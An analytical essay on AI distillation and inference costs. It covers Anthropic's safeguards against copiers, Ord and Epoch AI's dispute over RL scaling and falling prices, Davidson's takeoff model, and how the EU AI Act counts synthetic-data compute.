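Anthropic announced on 12 October that copiers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will keep working.

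Even a 99% reduction may leave copiers with enough data. If Alibaba did collect 1.5 trillion tokens, 1% would be 15 billion, more than three times the dataset DeepSeek used for its small models. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages cover only reasoning tokens. Copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, and those purchases are harder to stop.

Anthropic has turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic to defend against distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones.

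As another defence, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Small mistakes may not be enough, since the student models in Yu and colleagues' experiments learned almost as much from wrong solutions as from right ones.

Some evidence suggests that the defences have slowed a competitor. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source expects new US limits on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, to delay the model further. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model, that month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures will affect updates to existing models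 first, while the limits on computing will mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. By mid-October, the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### Free-riding or ordinary practice?

In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate, but complains that the accused companies used false identities, ignored its terms and exposed their customers' data, and that the copied models lack Claude's safeguards.

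Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China too. The s1 and OpenThoughts researchers, for example, used other developers' models as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Critics point out that American developers trained their models on books and web pages without asking the authors.

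The comparison with Inkling is limited because Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines had no need for fake accounts. Training on a competitor's outputs is ordinary practice, unlike fraud or secretly forwarding customers' data. The fraud makes little difference to the economics, though, because a company that used its real name, paid full price and trained on Claude's answers would contribute the same tiny share of the development cost.

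## Toby Ord and Epoch AI on whether running costs stay high

Toby Ord argues that developers will have to keep paying more per use to get further improvements from reasoning models. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any given capability falls fast, partly through distillation, so the high running costs may not last. Price data mostly support Epoch AI on existing capabilities, but distillation is only one reason they get cheaper after release, and the data don't show how much of the fall it accounts for.

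### Ord's argument

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued from three premises. One is that RL helps a model mainly by teaching it to make good use of a longer chain of thought. His evidence is the comparison described earlier between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, in which longer output accounted for most of the gain.

Another premise is that somebody has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model is used. Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But if most of the gain requires 30 times as many tokens, getting it makes the model 30 times as expensive to run. A developer can spread the training cost over more customers, but each new customer adds to the running cost.

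The remaining premise is that RL scales poorly, so developers can't easily replace long reasoning with more training. Ord bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. Each chart covers a roughly hundredfold increase in compute.

Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as much per tenfold increase. To get the same improvement from RL as from inference, a developer therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases:

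RL multiple = (inference multiple)^(inference slope / RL slope) = 100^(30/15) = 10,000

The result is sensitive to small differences in slope, because the slopes appear in the exponent. A rise from exactly 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which would lower the answer from 10,000 to about 4,300. In a later OpenAI chart covering the RL training of both o1 and o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies a multiple of about 7,400. Ord's figure is reasonable only as a round number.

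Ord also compares whole models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on two other benchmarks. This would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had another ten times as much RL, but Ord doesn't know that it did. If these models also improved in other ways, RL contributed even less than he assumes.

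### Why RL was cheap at first

RL looked like a bargain because developers started with so little of it. The table follows Ord's illustration, with pre-training compute set to 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row represents about the same improvement as tripling the number of reasoning tokens. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought other leading developers were probably not far behind. He concludes that developers have nearly run out of RL gains that take little compute, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

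More RL could still be worthwhile as a way to reduce inference compute. If it lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, it saves two-thirds of the inference compute. Going from the second row to the third takes 0.9 units of compute, so it reduces total compute if the model would otherwise use more than 1.35 units of inference over its lifetime. Going from the third to the fourth takes 9 units, which raises the threshold to 13.5. A very popular model might reach that, but the threshold for the next step would be ten times as high.

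Ord also estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match a jump such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that the same gain would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. He squares that figure for RL and gets a million times more RL compute, which he considers infeasible.

This figure depends even more heavily on the assumptions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models that reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much needed 111,300, which is 14 times fewer (about 1.2 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 given in the article). At that rate, 100 times more training compute is equivalent to about 200 times more inference compute, or 43,000 times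 more RL compute instead of a million. Even a 43,000-fold increase would be far more than a developer could manage if it already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepts much of this. On tasks a model can already solve, more inference often seems more efficient than more RL. RL can also make new tasks possible, but mostly by letting the model use longer outputs, which users then have to pay for.

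Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long running costs stay high. Ord analyzed running costs only for models that were the best available at release. Epoch AI points out that later models can do the same work for less. Developers can distill a strong model's reasoning into a smaller one, train models to reason more briefly, improve the software that runs them and buy better chips. Epoch AI estimates that together these reduce the cost of a given capability "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year.

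Its main example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini with high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 with low effort needed about 5 million to do the same. The cost fell by roughly a factor of three in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. The saving came from a model that cost more per token but reasoned much less, rather than from a smaller model that reasoned as long as before. This supports Epoch AI's claim about cost, but it is not an example of the kind of distillation DeepSeek used for R1's student models.

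Epoch AI also imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. After two years, the same job would cost $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold a year.

Epoch AI is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, that the charts contain few data points, and that outsiders don't know the details. Ord had already addressed the missing numbers in the November 2025 version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which includes a copy of the charts with relative compute marked on the axes. This copy confirms the hundredfold range.

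Better RL methods are a stronger objection. In one study that Epoch AI cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an RL algorithm from DeepSeek. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope and the inference slope stayed the same, the 10,000-fold requirement would fall to 100-fold. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change a lot. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was still a small part of training costs.

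Epoch AI has doubts about its own case too. Models below some size may be too small to have strong general abilities, no matter how developers distill them. This limit is related to the capacity gap described earlier. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle. They also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may partly reflect how researchers measure capability.

### How fast prices fall

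Epoch AI's range is a rough judgement, and other estimates differ widely from it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest prices available. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mock AIME.

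Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar calculation for the Intelligence Index, a set of tests from the company Artificial Analysis. The calculation used the cost of the cheapest model that reached each of several minimum scores. That cost fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated that capability-adjusted list prices per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, across the whole market. Zhu also cites a newer Epoch AI estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance across models and reasoning settings.

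| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | From 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a level of performance | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Varies by minimum score | Running the Intelligence Index at a minimum score | 73-fold (median) |
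| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token from a model of given capability | 1.7-fold |

The 73-fold figure is the least stable. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the more precise trends, it became 32,000-fold, mainly because o1 had been so expensive and used so many tokens. Leaving out the minimum score that o1 affected most brought it down to 27-fold. Converting short periods to yearly rates can easily produce such numbers. If a rival halves the cost of a capability two months after its release, that is a 64-fold yearly rate, even if the cost doesn't change again that year.

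How fast prices fall also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A new capability often starts at a high price, which gives competitors more room to undercut it.

Zhu's estimate is low partly because it covers typical models rather than only the cheapest good ones. Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA figure also drops, from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, when they include every model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell only about 2.3-fold a year among models in the top quarter of capability by January 2025 standards.

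The estimated decline also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's earlier estimate covered token prices from April 2023 to March 2025, when the market was young. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises it as a fall of more than tenfold for the same performance. Zhu's estimate starts in January 2025, and most of the decline came in a few steps that year. From January to July 2026, the estimated price at a given capability rose by 5%, though the uncertainty range is from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

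A price per token also leaves out changes in the number of tokens, which can bias the result either way. Early reasoning models produced far more tokens than their predecessors, so their price per token made them look cheaper than they were. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose while the cost of the work fell. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and couldn't establish whether that price had fallen.

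The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Emberson and Roodman are the most relevant to Ord's argument, because they follow the cheapest way to get a given result. They make Epoch AI's range look reasonable for benchmark performance, though not necessarily for real work. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, which might mean those models had seen the questions in training. Excluding the six barely changed the ranking of models, but with one standard correction for measurement error, it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold.

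Customers get most of these savings only if they switch models. In Zhu's data, the list price of a model already on the market fell by about 7% a year.

### How much of the fall comes from distillation

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They assumed that open models sell at close to cost, since anyone can run them, so a faster fall across all models than across open ones suggests growing competition. They then removed a 30% yearly fall in the cost of computing hardware. Their results imply this breakdown:

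| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

They attribute the remainder to algorithmic progress, in which they include distillation, better training data and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. None of the price studies above estimates distillation's share separately. The remainder is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only the best-value ones, the remainder on GPQA disappeared.

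Hardware may account for some of the remainder. Running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as the R1 example showed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore ran agents about 1.8 times as well per unit of computing capacity. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, the price of arithmetic understates hardware's contribution.

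The remainder also includes serving software. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Better software for storing or compressing data about earlier tokens lets one chip serve more users. These methods reduce the cost of a token without new training.

Developers can also improve small models without a teacher by training them on more data. The Chinchilla rule, the usual reference point, gives the model size that makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are shrinking relative to that size by about 42% a year, while their training data grow. Like distillation, this approach spends more on training to make each use cheaper.

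Single experiments give some idea of what distillation can contribute. R1's 7B student used nearly four times less compute than R1 per correct AIME answer, a larger saving than the yearly remainder in the table. But it was also much less accurate, so this doesn't show how much cheaper the same capability became. A proper estimate would compare the cost of running small models trained with and without a teacher when they reach the same score. DeepSeek did half of this when it trained a 32B model by distillation and, separately, by RL, but it didn't work out how much a model trained without a teacher would cost to run at the distilled model's score.

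Any such share would also depend on the teacher model. A developer can keep distilling cheaper versions of today's best model, but each new version has less to gain from the same teacher. If Ord is right that training gains are running out, distillation may eventually slow down too, because developers will have fewer new, stronger teachers to distill from.

### Small commercial models

Small models account for much of the price decline in Zhu's data. Two of the largest monthly falls came when GPT-4.1 mini and nano entered the data in May 2025 and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. Removing only GPT-5 nano would shrink September's fall by 43%, and removing only GPT-5 mini would shrink it by 21%.

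It isn't clear how much distillation helped here. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled but cites no statement from OpenAI, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba have reported how they distilled R1's student models and the smaller Qwen3 models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models could have several times fewer parameters than the full-size ones, based on how fast the mini models run.

Cheaper models seem to lose little in ordinary conversation. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. This average could hide a large difference on some questions. If GPT-5 always won on 12% of questions and people chose at random on the rest, it would also win 56% of the time.

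Epoch AI does find larger gaps on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual knowledge. The small models distilled from R1 had the same weakness. For a customer who needs obscure facts, the small model may be a poor substitute, even if most people can barely tell it from the larger one.

Longer reasoning doesn't always let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters. The larger one scored higher at every amount of reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally benefited more from extra reasoning on harder tests, though each estimate of the gain comes from only two reasoning settings.

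Even the highest benchmark scores can be a poor guide to practical use. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees. So a small model that matches a larger one's benchmark score may still not be able to replace it.

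### Larger tasks and harder thinking

Prices for a given capability can fall while customers' bills rise, because customers move on to newer capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of a given score fell, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that an AI's bills can rise because it does larger tasks or because it uses more compute for the same amount of work. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an AI does an hour's work for $5. If a later AI does ten hours' work for $50, the bill is ten times larger, but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person. If it needs $500 for that work, it costs 50% as much, and another tenfold rise in relative cost would make it more expensive than the person.

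Only the second case is the kind of inference scaling that worries Ord. Greenblatt expects an AI's costs to grow roughly in line with the size of the task at first, then much faster near the limit of its ability. He suggests that in some fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of the tasks might take eight times as much compute. Each doubling would then make the AI four times as expensive relative to a person. A better model can raise the limit of ability, so that larger tasks become possible at the same fraction of human cost.

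Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this cheaper kind, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented numbers to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence for it. A later Redwood Research analysis offers some support. In it, models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but when they did succeed, they were more likely to cost less than a set fraction of what a person would.

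The benchmark data fit Ord's view better. GPQA questions don't get longer from year to year, so a higher bill for the best score means more spending on the same task. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, about half of the progress on GPQA among the best-value models disappeared. The effect was much smaller on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. However, the median cost of running all of GPQA Diamond on a best-value model was only 8 cents, far below what an expert would charge, so spending could rise a lot before it mattered in Greenblatt's sense.

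How long running costs stay high also depends on whether users keep asking for the same things. The economist Tom Cunningham points out that a recurring problem needs long reasoning only once, because a service can store and reuse the answer or train the next model on it. If the reasoning produces new knowledge, such as a theorem, later models can build on it without deriving it again.

The saving depends on how much of the work is new. If a share r of requests recurs, the average cost per request is

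average cost = r × cheap cost + (1 − r) × full cost

Suppose long reasoning costs $1 per request and a distilled model can handle a familiar request for 5 cents. If 90% of requests are familiar, the average cost falls to 14.5 cents, about a sevenfold saving. If half are familiar, it falls to 52.5 cents, less than a twofold saving. Even if familiar requests cost nothing, the average cost could fall by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r), where r is the share of familiar requests, because every new problem still needs the full amount of reasoning.

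A request can also call for a familiar method but differ in its details. Distillation can help with such requests, while stored answers help only when the question is nearly the same. Distillation doesn't always work, though. Llama-2-70B, for example, never learned to solve school word problems without writing out the steps.

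## Tom Davidson's takeoff model: training and running costs in forecasts

A forecast of AI's economic effects has to estimate both when a system will first be able to do a job and when it will be cheap enough to use. Many forecasts address only the first, by estimating how much compute it takes to train such a system. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also includes the compute needed to run the system, and it allows developers to make up for too little training compute by using more inference compute. But it does not separately model distillation, which uses inference compute to produce training data.

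### Enough training and enough copies

Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses machine learning trends and comparisons with brains to estimate how much compute training a human-level AI would take. In that framework, the AI arrives once the largest training run is big enough, regardless of how much the AI costs to run.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps this condition and adds that, to automate a task, developers also need the chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people who do the task now. He mainly asks how long it will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to automating all of them. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a professional.

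Davidson measures compute as "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms need half as many FLOP for the same result, effective compute doubles. The unit is one FLOP used with 2020 algorithms.

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10³⁶ of these FLOP, 10,000 times as many as training AI that can do 20% of tasks. The summary says running each AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, but the central estimate in the full *Takeoff speeds report* is 10¹⁷.

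With either figure, the chips that carried out such a large training run could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. A four-month run lasts about 10⁷ seconds, so

copies = training FLOP / (10⁷ × FLOP per second for each copy)

| Training FLOP | Copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | Copies at 10¹⁷ | Copies at 10¹⁷, each with 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
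| 10³² | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Davidson also arrives at about 10 trillion copies, and with that many, the compute needed to run AI rarely limits automation in his model. This changes if training AGI takes much less compute than he expected. He warns that if it takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up AI research significantly.

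### Making up for a smaller training run

A model often does better if it thinks for longer or chooses the best of many attempts. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. So a training run ten times too small for AGI might still be enough if the AI gets 100 times as much thinking time. He guesses that extra thinking time could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), possibly more.

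In simplified form, AI can automate a task when

log₁₀(training compute) + min(cap, s/e) ≥ log₁₀(training requirement)

Here s is how many orders of magnitude (OOM) more running compute is available than fully trained AIs would need to replace the workers. The exchange rate e is the number of OOM of inference that replace one OOM of training, and the cap is the most training that extra inference can replace.

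The amount of work a weaker AI could do depends heavily on the exchange rate e, the number of OOM of inference needed to replace one OOM of training. Davidson imagines a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement for AGI, on chips that could run 100 billion AGIs. He supposes that the weaker AI could use those chips to do the work of 1 billion AGIs, so 2 OOM of inference replace 2 OOM of training (e = 1). His other example, with ten times less training and 100 times more thinking, implies e = 2. At that rate, the same chips would do the work of only 10 million AGIs.

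That is still far more than the tens of thousands of people who worked on leading AI software when he wrote, but not nearly enough to replace the world's workforce. The trade-off is therefore a more plausible way to automate AI research early than to automate the whole economy.

Including it brings Davidson's best-guess dates forward by about five years. His median year for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 for AGI in Bio Anchors, although both use the same range of training requirements. Higher spending on training and AI's own contribution to research also help explain the difference.

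### Running costs matter more if AGI comes early

Davidson mostly leaves out the cost of running AI, because he expects AI to be cheaper than a person at any task it can do. The *Takeoff speeds report* supports this by estimating the cost of matching the human brain's computing power. Renting an Nvidia A100 chip cost about $1 an hour and provided about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so renting that much computing power cost about $10 an hour.

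The report's central estimate for AGI is 100 times higher than that estimate for the brain, which would make it $1,000 an hour at the same price. Progress should reduce this before AGI arrives, but how much depends on the date. Suppose compute per dollar doubles every three years from 2023 and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two and a half years from 2020, which are roughly Davidson's starting rates. The cost per hour would then be:

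| Year AGI arrives | Normal thinking | 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $34 | $3,400 |
| 2033 | $2.70 | $270 |
| 2043 | $0.02 | $1.70 |

By 2043, even the AI with extra thinking costs less than almost any worker. In 2028 it would cost more than most professionals, so few customers could afford an AI that used extra thinking in place of training. Distillation would be more valuable in 2028, because general progress would have had less time to bring the cost down.

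The *Takeoff speeds report* allows in a footnote that the first AI to perform a valuable task might be very expensive to run and get cheaper later. It would then make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable than when it becomes possible.

### How much inference replaces how much training

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), from Epoch AI, gives the most detailed early estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference compute. It covers five techniques, including searching through moves in a game and generating many answers. For four of them, it plots curves of constant performance, along which a developer can trade training compute for inference compute or the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson count a trade as efficient if cutting one kind of compute by a small percentage requires raising the other by less than six times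 that percentage.

| Estimate | Extra inference (OOM) | Training saved (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks with several reasoning steps | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers that are cheap to check | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| Davidson's example | 2 | 1 |
| Ord's rule, from Forethought | 1.4 | 1 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 1 |
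| Ruiloba Portilla, recalculated | 1.2 | 1 |

The large savings in the third row apply only to tasks where a program can check up to a million attempts and failures do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, where longer thinking helps little.

The rate can also change as a model improves. In experiments with the board game Hex, weak programs needed about 1.6 OOM more search to make up for 1 OOM less training. Near perfect play, the program needed both, so the trade disappeared. Combining techniques has limited benefits because many work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save 2 to 3 OOM at most, which is close to the upper end of Davidson's range.

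Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, turns such findings into a rule of thumb:

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

He based it on work, including Villalobos and Atkinson's, in which one OOM of inference was often worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training. Dividing 1 by 0.7 gives the 1.4 in the table. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula because some tasks benefit far more from inference than others.

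Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 study also gives 1.4 OOM. But its GPQA token counts for two models whose training compute differs tenfold (1.6 million and 111,300) are only about 1.2 OOM apart. By those counts, an OOM of inference would be worth about 0.86 OOM of training.

Even 1.2 is probably too high as a measure of compute, because the study counts tokens and a larger model uses more FLOP per token. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, 100 times more training compute typically goes with ten times more running compute. By that rule, the better-trained models would use 3.2 times as many FLOP per token, and the others would need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 OOM. The study also compares models from different developers and dates. Its results fit the earlier estimates but can't narrow them down much.

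Whether using more inference compute to reduce training compute is worthwhile depends on how many answers the model generates. Suppose a developer can train with either 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 times as much inference compute per answer. If a normal answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but adds 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to every answer. It therefore uses less compute in total only up to about 3.7 billion answers. For this reason, Villalobos and Atkinson expect widely used models to need little compute per answer, while developers keep more capable versions that need more compute for themselves or a few customers.

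Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a reduction of at least one order of magnitude takes one to two orders of magnitude more training compute. One method they studied is pruning, which removes a model's least important parameters and retrains the rest. Pruning a model to a tenth of its size in steps of 20% takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

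Distillation seems to take much less compute than this. Making R1's 7B student took less than a thousandth of R1's training compute and cut the FLOP per token by a factor of five, though it also reduced accuracy. But a forecaster who used these figures as an exchange rate between training and inference compute would be leaving out the compute used to train the teacher and pre-train the student.

### The same token can count as running or training

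Davidson's model puts training compute and running compute in separate budgets, but a generated token can belong to either. When a customer asks a model for a proof, writing the proof uses running compute. If the developer then trains a successor on it, the same computation has also produced training data. Developers can't know in advance how much of what they generate for customers will be useful for training.

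Ord separates inference during deployment from inference during training because their effects differ. If each use of a new model takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks with it on release day. If the developer instead uses the extra inference to produce training data, the number of tasks needn't fall.

An RL training run includes inference, because the model generates the attempts it learns from. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and required about 2 trillion generated tokens. With R1's 37 billion active parameters, generating the tokens would take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP (2 × 37 billion × 2 trillion) and training on them would take 4.4 × 10²³. So about a quarter of the RL compute was inference, the same kind of computation used to serve customers.

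The total now looks too high. DeepSeek later reported using about 142,000 chip-hours of RL for R1 and the model before it. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, as Epoch AI assumes for a similar Nvidia model, that is only about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The split between generation and training depends on how many attempts the developer throws away, not on the total. If the model trained on only one in four of the tokens it generated, generation would make up 57% of the compute.

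Epoch AI points out that synthetic data makes it ambiguous what to count as reasoning training. For example, the RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pre-training compute, because the model had already learned from traces generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Counting only the RL would make it seem that adding reasoning takes almost no compute. Including the compute used to generate the traces would give a better estimate, but it would still omit the training of o3-mini.

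### What the law counts

The accounting has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in this total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, when the purpose is to improve a model before release. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI also count this compute.

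Whether generation compute is added to training compute can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion active parameters trains on them once. Generation takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 3 × 10²⁴. Neither exceeds the threshold by itself, but their total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP does.

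The rule would make no difference for most of the distilled models in the earlier sections. Even at the upper limit of 33 billion tokens, DeepSeek's data for R1's students took only about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate, or 0.02% of the threshold. Synthetic data adds much to the total only when developers generate it on the scale of pre-training.

Companies may find the total hard to calculate. If a developer buys text from a competitor's model, it probably doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has. It is also unclear how to treat an answer that a developer generated for a customer and only later decided to train on, because Recital 111 refers to the purpose of the computation, which may have changed since the answer was generated.

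Other proposals set separate limits for training and post-training. Ruiloba Portilla describes a plan from MIRI's Technical Governance Team for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. By the chip-hour calculation above, R1's own RL took about 4 × 10²² FLOP and the earlier model's took about 1.1 × 10²³, so R1 would exceed the post-training limit only if regulators counted the earlier model as part of its development.

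A training threshold can't cover everything a model does after release, no matter how much generated data it counts. Ord worries that a user could run a model below the threshold with enough inference to match one above it. Regulators could add deployment compute to the total, but then the same model might be legal for one use and restricted for another.

### From possible to affordable

Ord also suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than a person's wages. They would then exist for a while before they had much effect on the economy. The length of this delay depends on the starting cost C, the price P of having a person do the work, and the factor r by which the AI's cost falls each year:

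delay in years = ln(C/P) / ln(r)

Suppose an AI can first do a task for $50,000 and a person charges $1,000 for the same task. If the AI's cost falls tenfold a year, it becomes cheaper than the person after 1.7 years. At fivefold a year, it takes 2.4 years, and at twofold, 5.6 years. The previous section's price data don't rule out any of these rates, though the faster ones fit benchmark performance better.

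The delay also depends on the AI's success rate. If only half of its attempts succeed and the customer can easily spot the failures, each success costs twice as much. The delay then rises to 2.0 years if prices fall tenfold a year, and 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. If the customer can't spot the failures, a lower price doesn't solve the problem.

Some companies might pay $50,000 to have a task done in an hour instead of a month, and an AI developer might pay as much for research that leads to a better model. Villalobos and Atkinson expect developers to speed up their own research with expensive versions of their models. AI could therefore accelerate AI research well before it replaces many workers elsewhere.

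Davidson's model leaves out delays between developing an AI and using it, which he lists as a limitation. If every task had the same delay, automation would come later, but the time between 20% and 100% automation would stay about the same. Harder tasks probably cost more to automate at first, though, so their delays would be longer. If the tasks that complete the first 20% become affordable to automate after six months and the last ones after 2.4 years, a three-year takeoff would stretch to nearly five years.

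### Adding a generation budget

A forecaster could include distillation by dividing a developer's compute three ways:

total compute = training + generation + serving

Trace generation has its own budget because it uses compute that could serve customers now, but reduces the compute needed to serve them later. Suppose a developer has 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for inference, and its best model needs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task. It could complete 100 million tasks in the year. It could instead use three months' worth of this compute to generate traces, then use a separate training budget to train a student that needs a tenth as much compute per task.

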